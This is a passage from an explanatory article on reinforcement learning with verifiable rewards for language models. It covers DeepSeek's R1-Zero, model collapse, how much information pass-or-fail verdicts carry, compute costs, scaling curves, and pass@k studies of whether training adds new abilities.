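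Some of the AIME gain could in principle come from memorisation. DeepSeek removed text that matched the test questions but admits that this doesn't catch paraphrases. The strongest evidence against memorisation is that R1, the version with extra training, solved 75% of the problems in AIME 2025, which took place after it was trained, close to its 79.8% on AIME 2024.

The same approach failed on some weaker base models. DeepSeek first tried models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and neither improved much on AIME. The models tended to repeat themselves as their attempts got longer. DeepSeek concluded that a base model needs enough capacity for the approach to work. Size can't be the whole explanation, though, because RLVR did work on Alibaba's Qwen2-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in maths. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version that Alibaba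 had trained to follow instructions. The specialised model may have solved enough problems at the start to give reinforcement learning correct attempts to reinforce.

DeepSeek also tried to copy AlphaZero's search, without much success. A text can continue in far more ways than a chess game, and DeepSeek struggled to train a network that could judge half-finished solutions. Having the model write complete attempts and checking the final answers worked better.

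R1-Zero wasn't very usable because its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. It was also weak at tasks such as writing. For R1, DeepSeek combined reinforcement learning with filtering. It used an intermediate version of the model to generate several solutions to each question and kept the correct ones, which left about 600,000 examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation and other subjects. The whole set contains about 4.3 billion tokens, or 0.03% as many as DeepSeek used for pre-training.

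A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on this small dataset solved 72.6% of the AIME 2024 problems. DeepSeek also trained a Qwen base model of the same size with more than 10,000 steps of RLVR on the model's own attempts, and it solved only 47.0%. A stronger model's accepted solutions can therefore be better training data than a weaker model's own attempts, but a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to provide them.

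### Why unchecked output is different

Even if a model can learn from its own text, it is risky for developers to simply generate trillions of tokens and add them to the pre-training data. In work that first appeared in 2023, Shumailov and colleagues trained models on text from earlier models and found that the later ones could get much worse, which they called model collapse.

Suppose a model uses a rare word in one sentence out of 1,000, and it writes 1,000 sentences to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains the word. In that case, a successor trained only on those sentences never learns the word, and neither does any later model in the chain. The successor also learns its predecessor's mistakes.

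The frequencies in a large random sample of a model's output almost match the model's probabilities. If the model trains on that sample, the expected change is zero. The actual change comes from which sentences happened to be in the sample, and these errors accumulate from one round to the next.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (2024) argues that selecting the text by verification can prevent the decline, and analyses when it does. Its experiments include news summaries written by Meta's Llama 2. In the earlier example of 16 attempts with 4 passes, three quarters of the new training text would be wrong without checking, and a reliable verifier would leave only the 4 correct attempts.

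All 16 attempts came from the model, so the new information must be in the verdicts, which identify the 4 that worked. The verdicts depend on something outside the model, such as the rules of chess, a set of tests, or an answer that somebody worked out.

He and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning problems that another model had helped to create, using either verifiers written in code or solutions written by a model. The trained model's score on Big-Bench Hard, a set of 23 kinds of reasoning task, rose by 14% relative to its starting score with the verifiers and by 4% with the solutions. Even unchecked solutions can help a little, probably because they come from a stronger model.

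### What compute supplies

RLVR needs four inputs: tasks, attempts, verdicts, and a model that sometimes succeeds. AlphaZero and R1-Zero got them from very different places.

| Input | AlphaZero (chess) | R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | New positions without limit, from the rules | 80,000 to 90,000 questions, mostly from exams, contests and websites |
| Attempts | About 44 million games | About 5.3 million solutions |
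| Verdicts | The rules | Reference answers and software tests |
| A model that sometimes succeeds | Random play | A base model pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens |

Compute directly supplies only the attempts. Running a verifier takes some compute too, but someone first has to work out what it should accept. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its questions because their correctness was hard to determine, and generating more proofs would not have helped. Pre-training can produce a model that sometimes succeeds, but this takes large amounts of human text as well as compute. Developers can also have a model write new tasks, as He and colleagues did, but the tasks are useful only if they make sense and have accurate verifiers.

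The rules of the game set AlphaZero's problems and scored its attempts, so more compute could always produce new games with reliable results. Doubling the length of R1-Zero's training would have given DeepSeek more attempts at the same questions, including a growing number that the model could already answer every time.

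## How much compute does each piece of feedback cost?

For a model with N active parameters, generating a token takes about 2N FLOP and training on it takes another 6N. Generating and training on an attempt of T tokens therefore takes about 8NT FLOP.

If a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 10,000 tokens per attempt, each attempt takes 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^15 FLOP in total. About a fifth of the compute xAI used for Grok 4, 10^26 FLOP, would be enough for 12.5 billion attempts. Those attempts would produce 125 trillion tokens, slightly more than the roughly 100 trillion distinct tokens of useful text that Epoch AI estimates are on the public web.

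The verdicts add far less new information than that figure suggests. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The verdicts on the 125 trillion tokens therefore carry at most 12.5 billion bits, or about 1.6 gigabytes.

DeepSeek's training run for R1-Zero was much smaller. *LoRA Without Regret*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, counts one bit for each of the run's 5.3 million attempts, or about 660 kilobytes in total. The run used 101,000 chip-hours and cost $202,000, which works out to about 68 seconds of chip time and 4 cents per bit. These figures are minimums, because most verdicts carry less than a full bit.

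### How the pass rate changes the price

A verdict carries less information when it is easy to predict. If the model passes a task with probability p, the average information in one verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At a pass rate of 50%, this is exactly 1 bit. The table applies the formula to the 10,000-token attempts above. Its last column shows the share of 16-attempt groups in which every attempt fails, (1 − p)^16.

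| Pass rate | Bits per attempt | FLOP per bit | Groups of 16 with no success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 8 × 10^15 | 0.002% |
| 25% | 0.81 | 9.9 × 10^15 | 1% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 × 10^16 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 7.0 × 10^17 | 98% |
| 0.01% | 0.0015 | 5.4 × 10^18 | 99.8% |

At a pass rate of 1%, each success provides 6.6 bits of information, but the model needs 100 attempts on average to get one, and each failure provides almost none. GRPO also gets no training signal from the 85% of groups in which every attempt fails.

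The formula is symmetrical, so a verdict at a pass rate of 99% also carries only 0.08 bits. Training a model to be reliable at something it can already do therefore takes a lot of compute, and many practical uses need success rates above 99%.

The essay *bits per sample* uses the same formula to explain why reinforcement learning works so badly on an untrained model. Suppose such a model has to continue the phrase "The sky is" and picks at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. In pre-training, it is given the right token, "blue", which provides 16.6 bits of information. In reinforcement learning, it is told only whether its guess was right. The guess is almost always wrong, so the average verdict provides only about 0.0002 bits. The essay also assumes that each tenfold improvement in the pass rate takes about the same compute. If so, a model trained from scratch by reinforcement learning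 would use most of its compute before the verdicts provided much information.

Developers avoid this by starting from a good base model and choosing tasks of suitable difficulty, but finding those tasks also takes compute. Dylan Patel and a co-author at the research firm SemiAnalysis give an example in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Alibaba used fewer than 4,000 questions in one stage of training its Qwen model, and each had to be as hard as possible for the model while still within its abilities. To check a question's difficulty, a developer has to run the model on it several times. If the model attempts each candidate question 16 times and the developer keeps one question in ten, each question kept requires 160 attempts before training begins.

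### How the length of the task changes the price

An attempt of a million tokens takes at least 100 times as much compute as one of 10,000 and still ends in a single verdict. The true multiple is higher because the 2N rule leaves out the extra work a model does on each new token to take account of everything before it. Cotra's effective horizon represents the same problem of needing more compute for each piece of feedback.

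For comparison, the same 10^26 FLOP would pre-train the model on about 167 trillion tokens. If each token supplied 3 bits, an estimate discussed below, that would be 500 trillion bits.

| Tokens per attempt | Attempts for 10^26 FLOP | Maximum information | Pre-training's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 125 billion | 125 billion bits | 4,000 times |
| 10,000 | 12.5 billion | 12.5 billion bits | 40,000 times |
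| 100,000 | 1.25 billion | 1.25 billion bits | 400,000 times |
| 1 million | 125 million | 125 million bits | 4 million times |

Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, made this comparison in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). Picking one token from a language model's vocabulary of 50,000 or 100,000 takes about 16 bits, so a token can supply at most that much information. It supplies about 11 bits to a model that knows how common each token is, and only about 3 bits to one that can also use the preceding text to predict it. Ord thinks the 3-bit figure holds for most of pre-training.

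He checks it against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10^12 parameters and 10^13 training tokens. At roughly 30 bits per parameter, that is about 3 bits of storage per token. The check is loose because it assumes that a model can fill nearly all of those bits.

Ord notes that the first version of DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version used about 23,000. Longer tasks need far more. METR, which measures how long a task AI systems can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens per task, counting both what it read and what it wrote. o3 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens per task. At that rate, reinforcement learning on such tasks with pass-or-fail verdicts would provide less than one bit of information per million tokens. He also quotes the writer Steve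 Newman, who says progress would be slow if a model learned only one bit from each month-long project.

Ord suggests that reinforcement learning teaches narrow skills in depth, as it did with DeepMind's game-playing programs, while pre-training teaches thousands of subjects at once, including many the developer never had in mind. If he is right, models that get more of their training from reinforcement learning will improve at the tasks developers choose and show fewer unexpected abilities elsewhere. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he also links the shortage of information to the poor returns he finds from adding compute.

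### Why a few bits can be enough

The arithmetic gives an upper limit on the information a model receives, and Ord notes that the model may learn less than this in either kind of training. He also accepts that some information is more useful than the rest. Whether the model succeeded at a task nearly always matters for that task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters for anything.

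For improving R1-Zero's performance on AIME, a bit from a verdict was far more useful than a bit from ordinary text. R1-Zero's verdicts supplied 5.3 million bits. At 3 bits per token, that is equivalent to fewer than 2 million tokens of pre-training text, or about a dozen novels, and adding a dozen novels to pre-training would not have produced the same improvement.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post written partly in reply to Ord, attributes this to what each method optimises. Next-token prediction trains the model to get every word right, most of which have little to do with whether a solution works, while reinforcement learning trains it only to succeed. The post points out that filtering, which provides a signal for every token of the successful attempts, works less well in practice than reinforcement learning on pass-or-fail rewards.

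In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues froze a Qwen2.5 model with 7.6 billion parameters and trained only 13 new numbers (26 bytes), which fixed matrices spread across the network's weights. GRPO raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 76% to 91%. Ordinary training on worked solutions raised it to only 83%, and needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match GRPO.

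Some of the gain on GSM8K may come from learning the expected answer format, since the untrained model scored 88.2% on the same benchmark in another of the paper's comparisons. The results on harder problems are more persuasive. Training just 13 numbers (26 bytes) raised the average score across six mathematics benchmarks from 40.3% to 50.1%, about two thirds of the improvement from training all 7.6 billion, which raised it to 55.2%. The worked solutions came from outside the model, and Morris and colleagues note that training on the model's own text might give different results. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pre-training.

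Thinking Machines Lab found the same pattern with a larger adapter (an adapter is a set of extra parameters, few relative to the model, that are trained while the rest of the model stays fixed). Its run on about 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each, could supply at most 320,000 bits. The smallest adapter the lab tried had 3 million parameters and learned as well as full training did.

If such a small change is enough, the base model must already have had most of the ability, and reinforcement learning made it use that ability more often. This answers Ord's objection, but only for tasks that a base model can nearly do. The 2026 reply concedes that reinforcement learning can't teach a model something that takes a great many bits to learn, such as a language. Developers now often add a stage called mid-training, which continues next-token training on material that resembles the later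 tasks, so that the model succeeds at them often enough for reinforcement learning to begin.

AlphaZero learned from its search program's preferred moves as well as from results, so each game gave the network dozens of training signals. It is therefore not a counterexample, even though it started from random play.

### Getting more information from each attempt

A developer can do something similar for a language model by grading more than the final result, most simply by giving partial credit. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) trained a model with 0.8 billion parameters to answer questions using a search tool. One reward counted only exact matches with the reference answer, and two others gave credit for answers that partly overlapped with it. The exact-match reward did worst in all three repetitions, even when the researchers scored the models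 by exact matches.

Partial credit probably helps because it makes identical rewards within a group less common, though the researchers did not establish this. They tested only one small model on one set of training questions. Even with finer scores, Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from each reward, although a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32.

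Another approach is to train a second network to estimate, partway through an attempt, how likely the attempt is to succeed. A good estimate would let the developer stop hopeless attempts early and reward the steps that improved the odds. Developers disagree about whether this is worthwhile. GRPO doesn't use such a network, and the 2026 reply to Ord reports that adding one to a language model usually makes results worse. But Patel and AJ expect the leading companies to keep using variants of PPO, an older algorithm that includes one. They also say that OpenAI's internal version of PPO differs substantially from the public one, so published comparisons may not settle whether the second network helps.

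The largest measured savings come from having a stronger model grade every token. In on-policy distillation, the student model writes an attempt and the teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token at that point. The reward for a token is

log p_teacher − log p_student

which is negative if the student was more inclined to write the token than the teacher would have been. An attempt of 10,000 tokens then produces 10,000 grades. The teacher doesn't have to write anything, and it can score all the tokens in parallel, which is much faster than generating them one at a time.

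Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports figures from Alibaba's work on Qwen3. Reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 55.0% to 67.6% in 17,920 hours of time on GPUs, the chips that developers use for most training. Distillation from a teacher model raised it from the same starting score to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth of the time.

That comparison leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. In its own experiment, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter base model with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result to teach a fresh copy of the same base model. The copy matched its teacher in fewer than 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less compute, but only because the reinforcement learning run had already produced a strategy that worked. The company concludes that most of the compute in reinforcement learning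 goes into searching for a good strategy, and that a model can learn the strategy with little compute once another model has it.

A frontier developer can use token-by-token grading by a teacher model to pass a large model's skills to smaller ones, but it has no stronger teacher for the large model. *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation* (Xu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) recommends using scarce checked examples with pass-or-fail rewards on models that can discover better behaviour, then using token-by-token grading to transfer that behaviour to a smaller model. Teacher grading may also be least dependable on long tasks, where pass-or-fail verdicts are scarcest. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a blog post about follow-up research, describes these grades as "surprisingly brittle" on such tasks.

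*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck et al., 2026) describes a way to get detailed grades without a stronger model. When a program fails its tests, the computer usually returns details of the failure. For example, it might report a division by zero on line 73 and the input that caused it. The researchers showed the model this message and had it recalculate how likely it would have been to write each token of its failed attempt. Tokens that become less likely get a negative grade. The model doesn't have to write a new attempt, so the extra computation is small.

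An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained with this method scored 48.8% on LiveCodeBench, a collection of competitive programming problems, compared with 41.2% when trained with an improved version of GRPO. The method matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Unlike GRPO, it can also learn from a group in which every attempt fails.

The method can help even if the verifier returns only pass or fail, as long as at least one attempt in the group passes. The model then regrades its failed attempts using the successful one as a reference. On science questions and tool-use tasks, this raised the average final score from 66.6% to 70.2%. GRPO was still ahead after five hours of training in three of the ten combinations of model and subject. On chemistry, however, one model reached 80.0% with the new method and 57.5% with the better version of GRPO.

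These grades come from the model's own judgement, which may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that self-distillation updates can fail to raise the average reward, even under idealised conditions. It also criticises existing methods for grading each token in isolation, since an early decision may cause trouble only much later. It proposes an algorithm that passes later disagreements back to earlier tokens.

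So far, the compute saved without a stronger teacher is modest compared with the increase it needs to offset. Using a quarter as many attempts would cut the compute needed for a given result almost fourfold, while going from 10,000 tokens per attempt to a million raises the compute per verdict a hundredfold. Richer feedback should help more on long tasks, because there is more to report than a single result, but the measured results described here come from experiments on fairly short tasks.

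### Environments and waiting time

The 8NT formula covers only the model, but the developer also has to run the compiler, browser or simulator in which the model acts. According to Patel and AJ, most environments run on separate servers with ordinary processors, and computer-use tasks may occupy a virtual machine and a browser for several hours. They give no prices, so the following comparison uses assumed prices.

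Suppose an AI chip costs $2 an hour, as DeepSeek assumed, and averages 10^14 FLOP per second. The million-token attempt in the earlier example would then take 8,000 seconds of chip time and cost about $4.40. If the model writes 100 tokens a second, the attempt lasts nearly three hours. Renting a virtual machine for that time at 10 cents an hour would add about 30 cents, or 7%. This fits Cotra's assumption that nearly all the computation goes into running the model.

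The assumption could fail in two ways. First, Patel and AJ see a case for much more elaborate environments, which might each use tens or hundreds of processors to be realistic and hard to exploit. With 100 processors at the same hourly price each, the environment in this example would cost $30, compared with $4.40 for the model. Second, detailed visual simulations need chips that can render graphics, which most AI chips do badly.

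Developers also lose money when AI chips sit idle. A chip waiting for a web page to load or a test suite to run costs $2 an hour, 20 times the assumed price of the virtual machine. Attempts in a group finish at different times, so chips that have finished the short ones may have to wait for the longest. Developers can fill the gaps with other attempts, but this requires careful engineering. An environment that crashes after two hours also wastes everything the model did in it.

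Some outcomes take time regardless of how many chips the developer has. A model that controls the temperature of a furnace can get feedback fairly quickly, but experiments in biology and chip manufacturing run only as fast as the physical process allows. If each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps had to wait a week for results, the run would take 200 years. Even Thinking Machines Lab's 70-step experiment would take 16 months.

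More compute lets a developer run more attempts during each wait, and a larger batch may reduce the number of steps needed, but the experiments don't finish any sooner. The developer could start new attempts before the old results arrive, but the model would then be learning from attempts made by an older version of itself. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* reports that this can stall or destabilise language model training.

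## How far does more compute go before the gains flatten?

Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how much a model improves as it trains on more verdicts. In their experiments, the pass rate rose steeply at first, then flattened at a level that depended on the model and the details of training.

### The S-shaped curve

Most of the experiments used a language model with 8 billion parameters and a collection of about 53,000 maths problems with known answers. The researchers set 1,000 problems aside for testing and trained on the rest. After every 100 training steps, the model attempted each test problem 16 times, and its average pass rate gave one point on a graph. After an initial period, the points followed this curve:

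R_C = R_0 + (A − R_0) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R_C is the pass rate after training with compute C, and R_0 is the pass rate at the start. A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises around that point. The equation assumes a fixed model and a fixed set of tasks, so extra compute means more passes through the same problems.

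The largest run used 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but trained a much smaller model. Its curve has a ceiling of 64.5%, a B of 1.70 and a C_mid of about 10,900 GPU-hours. With these values, the equation shows how quickly the returns diminish.

| GPU-hours | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|
| 10,900 | 50% |
| 25,000 | 80% |
| 50,000 | 93% |
| 100,000 | 98% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.95% |

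The second 50,000 GPU-hours bought only about 5% of the possible gain. Another 900,000 would have bought 2%.

The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the later measurements fell close to it. They did the same with Meta's Llama 4 Scout, a larger sparse model with 17 billion active parameters, predicting results at 45,000 GPU-hours from the first 16,000. When they repeated a smaller run three times, the fitted ceiling varied by up to 1.5 percentage points in either direction, so they treat differences of less than 2 points as noise. Both predictions extended the curves by a factor of only two or three, so they are weak evidence about what would happen with 100 times more compute.

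The predicted ceiling also depends heavily on the choice of curve. Researchers usually describe pre-training with a power law, in which each tenfold increase in compute shrinks the remaining gap by the same proportion. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to the largest run, using the data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, and it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem. With only the data from 5,000 hours onwards, it predicted a ceiling of 74%. The S-shaped curve predicted 64.5% both times, about where the run levelled off.

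### What raises the ceiling

A developer can reach a higher ceiling by changing the setup, though some of the changes slow the early part of training.

| Change | Ceiling before | Ceiling after |
|---|---|---|
| More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer | 52% | 61% |
| Longer attempts (14,000 to 32,000 tokens) | 61% | 64.5% |
| More attempts per training step (768 to 2,048) | 61% | 64.5% |
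| Larger model (8 billion parameters to Scout) | 61% | 71% |

More precise arithmetic helps because developers generate attempts with one program and train the model with another, and the two programs calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update rule is very sensitive to these differences. Two newer update rules, CISPO and GSPO, reached much higher ceilings than DAPO, a popular variant of GRPO.

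Longer attempts and larger batches both raised the performance ceiling, but they also raised C_mid, the compute needed to reach half the eventual gain, from about 2,500 GPU-hours to about 11,000. A developer who compared setups after a short run would therefore have picked the one with the lower ceiling. Other choices, such as how to average the update over tokens, mostly affected how quickly the model approached its ceiling.

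Some of the low ceilings seem to reflect faulty training rather than a limit on what the model could learn. Khatri and colleagues combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL, then removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. Nearly all of these runs ended within 2 points of each other. Removing the arithmetic fix made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model, although the fix had added 9 points to an earlier recipe. Their GRPO run, by contrast, became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours because too many attempts hit the length limit before finishing.

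Researchers agree less about how many attempts to make at each problem. Khatri and colleagues tried between 8 and 32 with the total batch size fixed and found little difference, though they allow that clearer differences might appear with much larger batches. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number rises with the compute budget and then levels off, so a developer with a small budget should cover more problems and one with a large budget should make more attempts at each.

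The larger model had the highest ceiling in the study, and it surpassed the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. This comparison excludes the compute used to pre-train the larger model.

### What model size changes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied model size more systematically. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, at seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, with GRPO on more than 50,000 maths problems. Their measure was the failure rate, L, on 500 problems they had held back. It followed a power law:

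log L = −k(N) · log C + E(N)

C is compute and E(N) sets the starting level for a model with N parameters. The slope, k(N), says how much the model gains from each increase in compute, and it rises with size towards a limit:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N_0/N)

In one of the fits for base models, K_max is 0.135 and N_0, the size at which a model has half the maximum slope, is 13.1 billion parameters. The table shows what these values imply.

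| Model size | Slope k | Fewer failures from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.047 | 10% | 2.5 million times |
| 32 billion | 0.096 | 20% | 1,400 times |
| 72 billion | 0.114 | 23% | 430 times |
| Unlimited | 0.135 | 27% | 170 times |

Larger models gain more from the same compute, but the advantage grows slowly beyond 32 billion parameters. With a small compute budget, the 32-billion-parameter model even outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one, because each of its steps used less compute and it could take more of them. The larger model overtook it as the budget grew.

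A power law of this kind has no ceiling, because the failure rate keeps falling toward zero. That conflicts with Khatri and colleagues' result, but both studies could be measuring parts of the same curve. The middle of an S-shaped curve can look like a straight line on these axes, and in an appendix Tan and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve with a permanent floor on the failure rate, which also matched their data well. The estimate of the compute needed to halve failures is therefore probably too low, because it assumes that the straight line continues indefinitely. However, Tan and colleagues limited each attempt to 4,096 tokens, and Khatri and colleagues found that longer attempts raise the ceiling.

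The same equations fitted Meta's Llama 3 models, though with lower scores and slopes. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached about 50% on the test problems, compared with about 59% for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. So models of nearly the same size can respond quite differently to the same training.

Training on maths improved results on other maths benchmarks, from grade-school problems to AIME, but did little for programming or science questions. Some of the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

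### How much does reinforcement learning buy compared with longer thinking?

A developer can also improve a model's answers by letting it write more before answering, which takes more inference compute (the compute used to run a model after training). In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates that reinforcement learning compute must grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a 100-fold increase in inference compute.

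Ord concludes that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases in compute as inference does to raise accuracy by the same amount. He bases this on two graphs that OpenAI published when it announced o1, which plot the model's accuracy on AIME against training compute and against inference compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic and cover a factor of about 100. Over that range, accuracy rose from roughly 20% to 80% with more inference and from 33% to 66% with more reinforcement learning, so the training line is about half as steep.

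Ord's 10,000 is a round figure, and the readings imply a smaller one. At 33 percentage points per 100-fold increase in compute, a rise of 60 points takes about 4,300 times more compute. A later OpenAI graph, covering the training of both o1 and o3, shows accuracy rising from 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase, which implies about 7,400 times more compute for the same 60-point rise. The difference hardly affects Ord's argument.

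Ord also compares successive models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, and o3 matched o1's scores with about a third as many tokens. On two other benchmarks, GPT-5 matched o3's scores with about a third as many tokens. Ord says this would fit the same pattern if GPT-5 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o3, but OpenAI hasn't published the figure, so the second comparison adds little support.

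Developers could accept these returns because they started with very little reinforcement learning compute. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pre-training, increasing it tenfold raises total training compute by only about 9%. Once the two are equal, as a chart from xAI suggests they were for Grok 4, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability beyond GPT-5 before further scaling required large increases in total compute.

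Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute, and Ord estimates that an equivalent step would take a million times more reinforcement learning compute. He combines his own ratio with other researchers' rough estimate that a 100-fold increase in training improves performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in inference. An error in either ratio could change the result by orders of magnitude.

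Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that Ord read the slopes from only a few points on graphs whose axes had no compute figures. He has since found a version of the o1 graph with relative amounts marked, which confirms the factor of 100, but the evidence is still a few points from one company. Epoch AI's stronger objection is that the slope depends on the training recipe. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, ScaleRL's curve is more than twice as steep as GRPO's, though the comparison used far less compute than OpenAI did. OpenAI also had little reason to make o1's reinforcement learning efficient while it was such a small part of the total cost.

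Commenters on Ord's essay questioned his explanation that the verdicts carry too little information. If the shortage were the same throughout training, it would multiply the compute needed for every improvement by the same factor and leave the slope on a logarithmic graph unchanged. But attempts that get longer during training could change the slope. If their length grows in proportion to the number of steps taken, total compute grows with the square of that number, so 100 times more compute allows only 10 times more steps, which alone would halve the slope. R1-Zero's attempts did get much longer, so length probably explains part of what Ord found.

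ScaleRL's curves are much steeper than the one Ord describes. With a B of 1.70, going from 20% to 80% of the possible gain takes only about five times more compute. The two are not directly comparable, because ScaleRL's percentages are shares of the gain possible with one model and one set of problems, while Ord's are scores on AIME. One possible explanation for the difference in steepness is that OpenAI changed the tasks or the length of attempts as it scaled up, so that its long, shallow line joins several short S-shaped curves. OpenAI has not published enough information to check this.

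Another objection is that comparing equal gains misses the main purpose of training. Reinforcement learning can enable a model to do tasks it would otherwise fail however long it thought. Epoch AI gives many of METR's longer tasks as examples. But it agrees with Ord that the model usually does these tasks by writing much longer outputs, so the developer pays for the improvement again each time someone uses it. Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with its predecessor and found that a small part of the gain appeared at the same output length, while most depended on the new model's ability to make good use of outputs about 30 times longer.

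Later models have reduced this running cost. According to Epoch AI, in April 2025 OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score around 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the price of a fixed level of ability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the fall, because small models trained to imitate larger ones do particularly well on them.

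That answers Ord's worry about running costs better than it answers his claim about training. Frontier models have kept improving since he wrote, but their developers rarely disclose how much reinforcement learning they used, so outsiders can't tell how much of the progress came from more training compute and how much from better methods or new tasks.

### New abilities or more reliable old ones?

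The ceiling could be low for a more basic reason. Reinforcement learning reinforces attempts that the model already makes, so it might only make existing abilities more reliable. Researchers test this with pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Pass@1 is the ordinary pass rate. Pass@256 measures whether a model can find a solution in any of 256 attempts. In April 2025, Yue, Chen and colleagues compared base models with RLVR-trained versions of them. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with many. *AGPO* (2026), which proposes a way to avoid the problem, describes the effect as a loss, because the trained model no longer produces correct solutions to some problems that the base model could solve.

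A made-up benchmark of 60 medium problems and 40 hard ones shows how both results can hold at once. The base model solves a medium problem in 30% of attempts and a hard one in 2%. Training raises the success rate on medium problems to 80%, but the model comes to rely on methods that suit those problems, and its success rate on hard ones drops to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
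|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 48.0% |
| 4 | 48.7% | 59.9% |
| 16 | 70.8% | 60.1% |
| 64 | 89.0% | 60.3% |
| 256 | 99.8% | 61.0% |

The trained model is far better for someone who wants one good answer, but the base model is better when there are 16 attempts and a verifier to pick out a correct one.

GRPO does little to preserve performance on the hard problems in this example. At a pass rate of 2%, all 16 attempts fail in 72% of groups, and those groups provide no training signal, while updates from the medium problems keep changing the same parameters. According to *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), training helps if the model's most common answer is correct, and does harm if the correct answer is present but less common than a wrong one. Most of the advantage of the paper's proposed method came from not losing problems that the base model could sometimes solve.

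Pass@k has its own weaknesses as a test of ability. Every answer on AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 256 tries about 23% of the time. Some of a base model's successes at large k may be lucky answers that follow bad reasoning. The result also depends on how many attempts the researchers allow, because a model that fails a problem 256 times might solve it on the thousandth attempt.

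The best-known counter-evidence, *ProRL*, came a month after Yue and colleagues' paper. Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks. Khatri and colleagues report that this took 16,000 GPU-hours and that the model found solution strategies the base model didn't have. On some benchmarks it rivalled larger models. The training method was designed to keep the attempts varied and to stop the model from changing too much at once, which may have prevented the kind of loss in the example above. *ProRL* shows that longer training can add new strategies to a small model, though such a model may have had more left to learn than a frontier model.

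### What later experiments found

Training seems to make some problems solvable while the model loses the ability to solve others. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked which problems a model could solve at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) as training went on. The model learned to solve a noticeable share of the problems that the base model couldn't, but it also stopped solving others, and these losses increasingly offset the gains. A fall in total pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that the model has learned nothing new.

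The same paper sorted problems by how many of the model's eight attempts succeeded and trained on one group at a time. Training only on problems where none succeeded raised pass@256 above the base model's on both benchmarks tested, though ordinary GRPO can learn from such problems only if some later attempts pass. Training on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, and the declines were larger for easier groups. These results suggest that much of the decline comes from training on problems the model can already solve.

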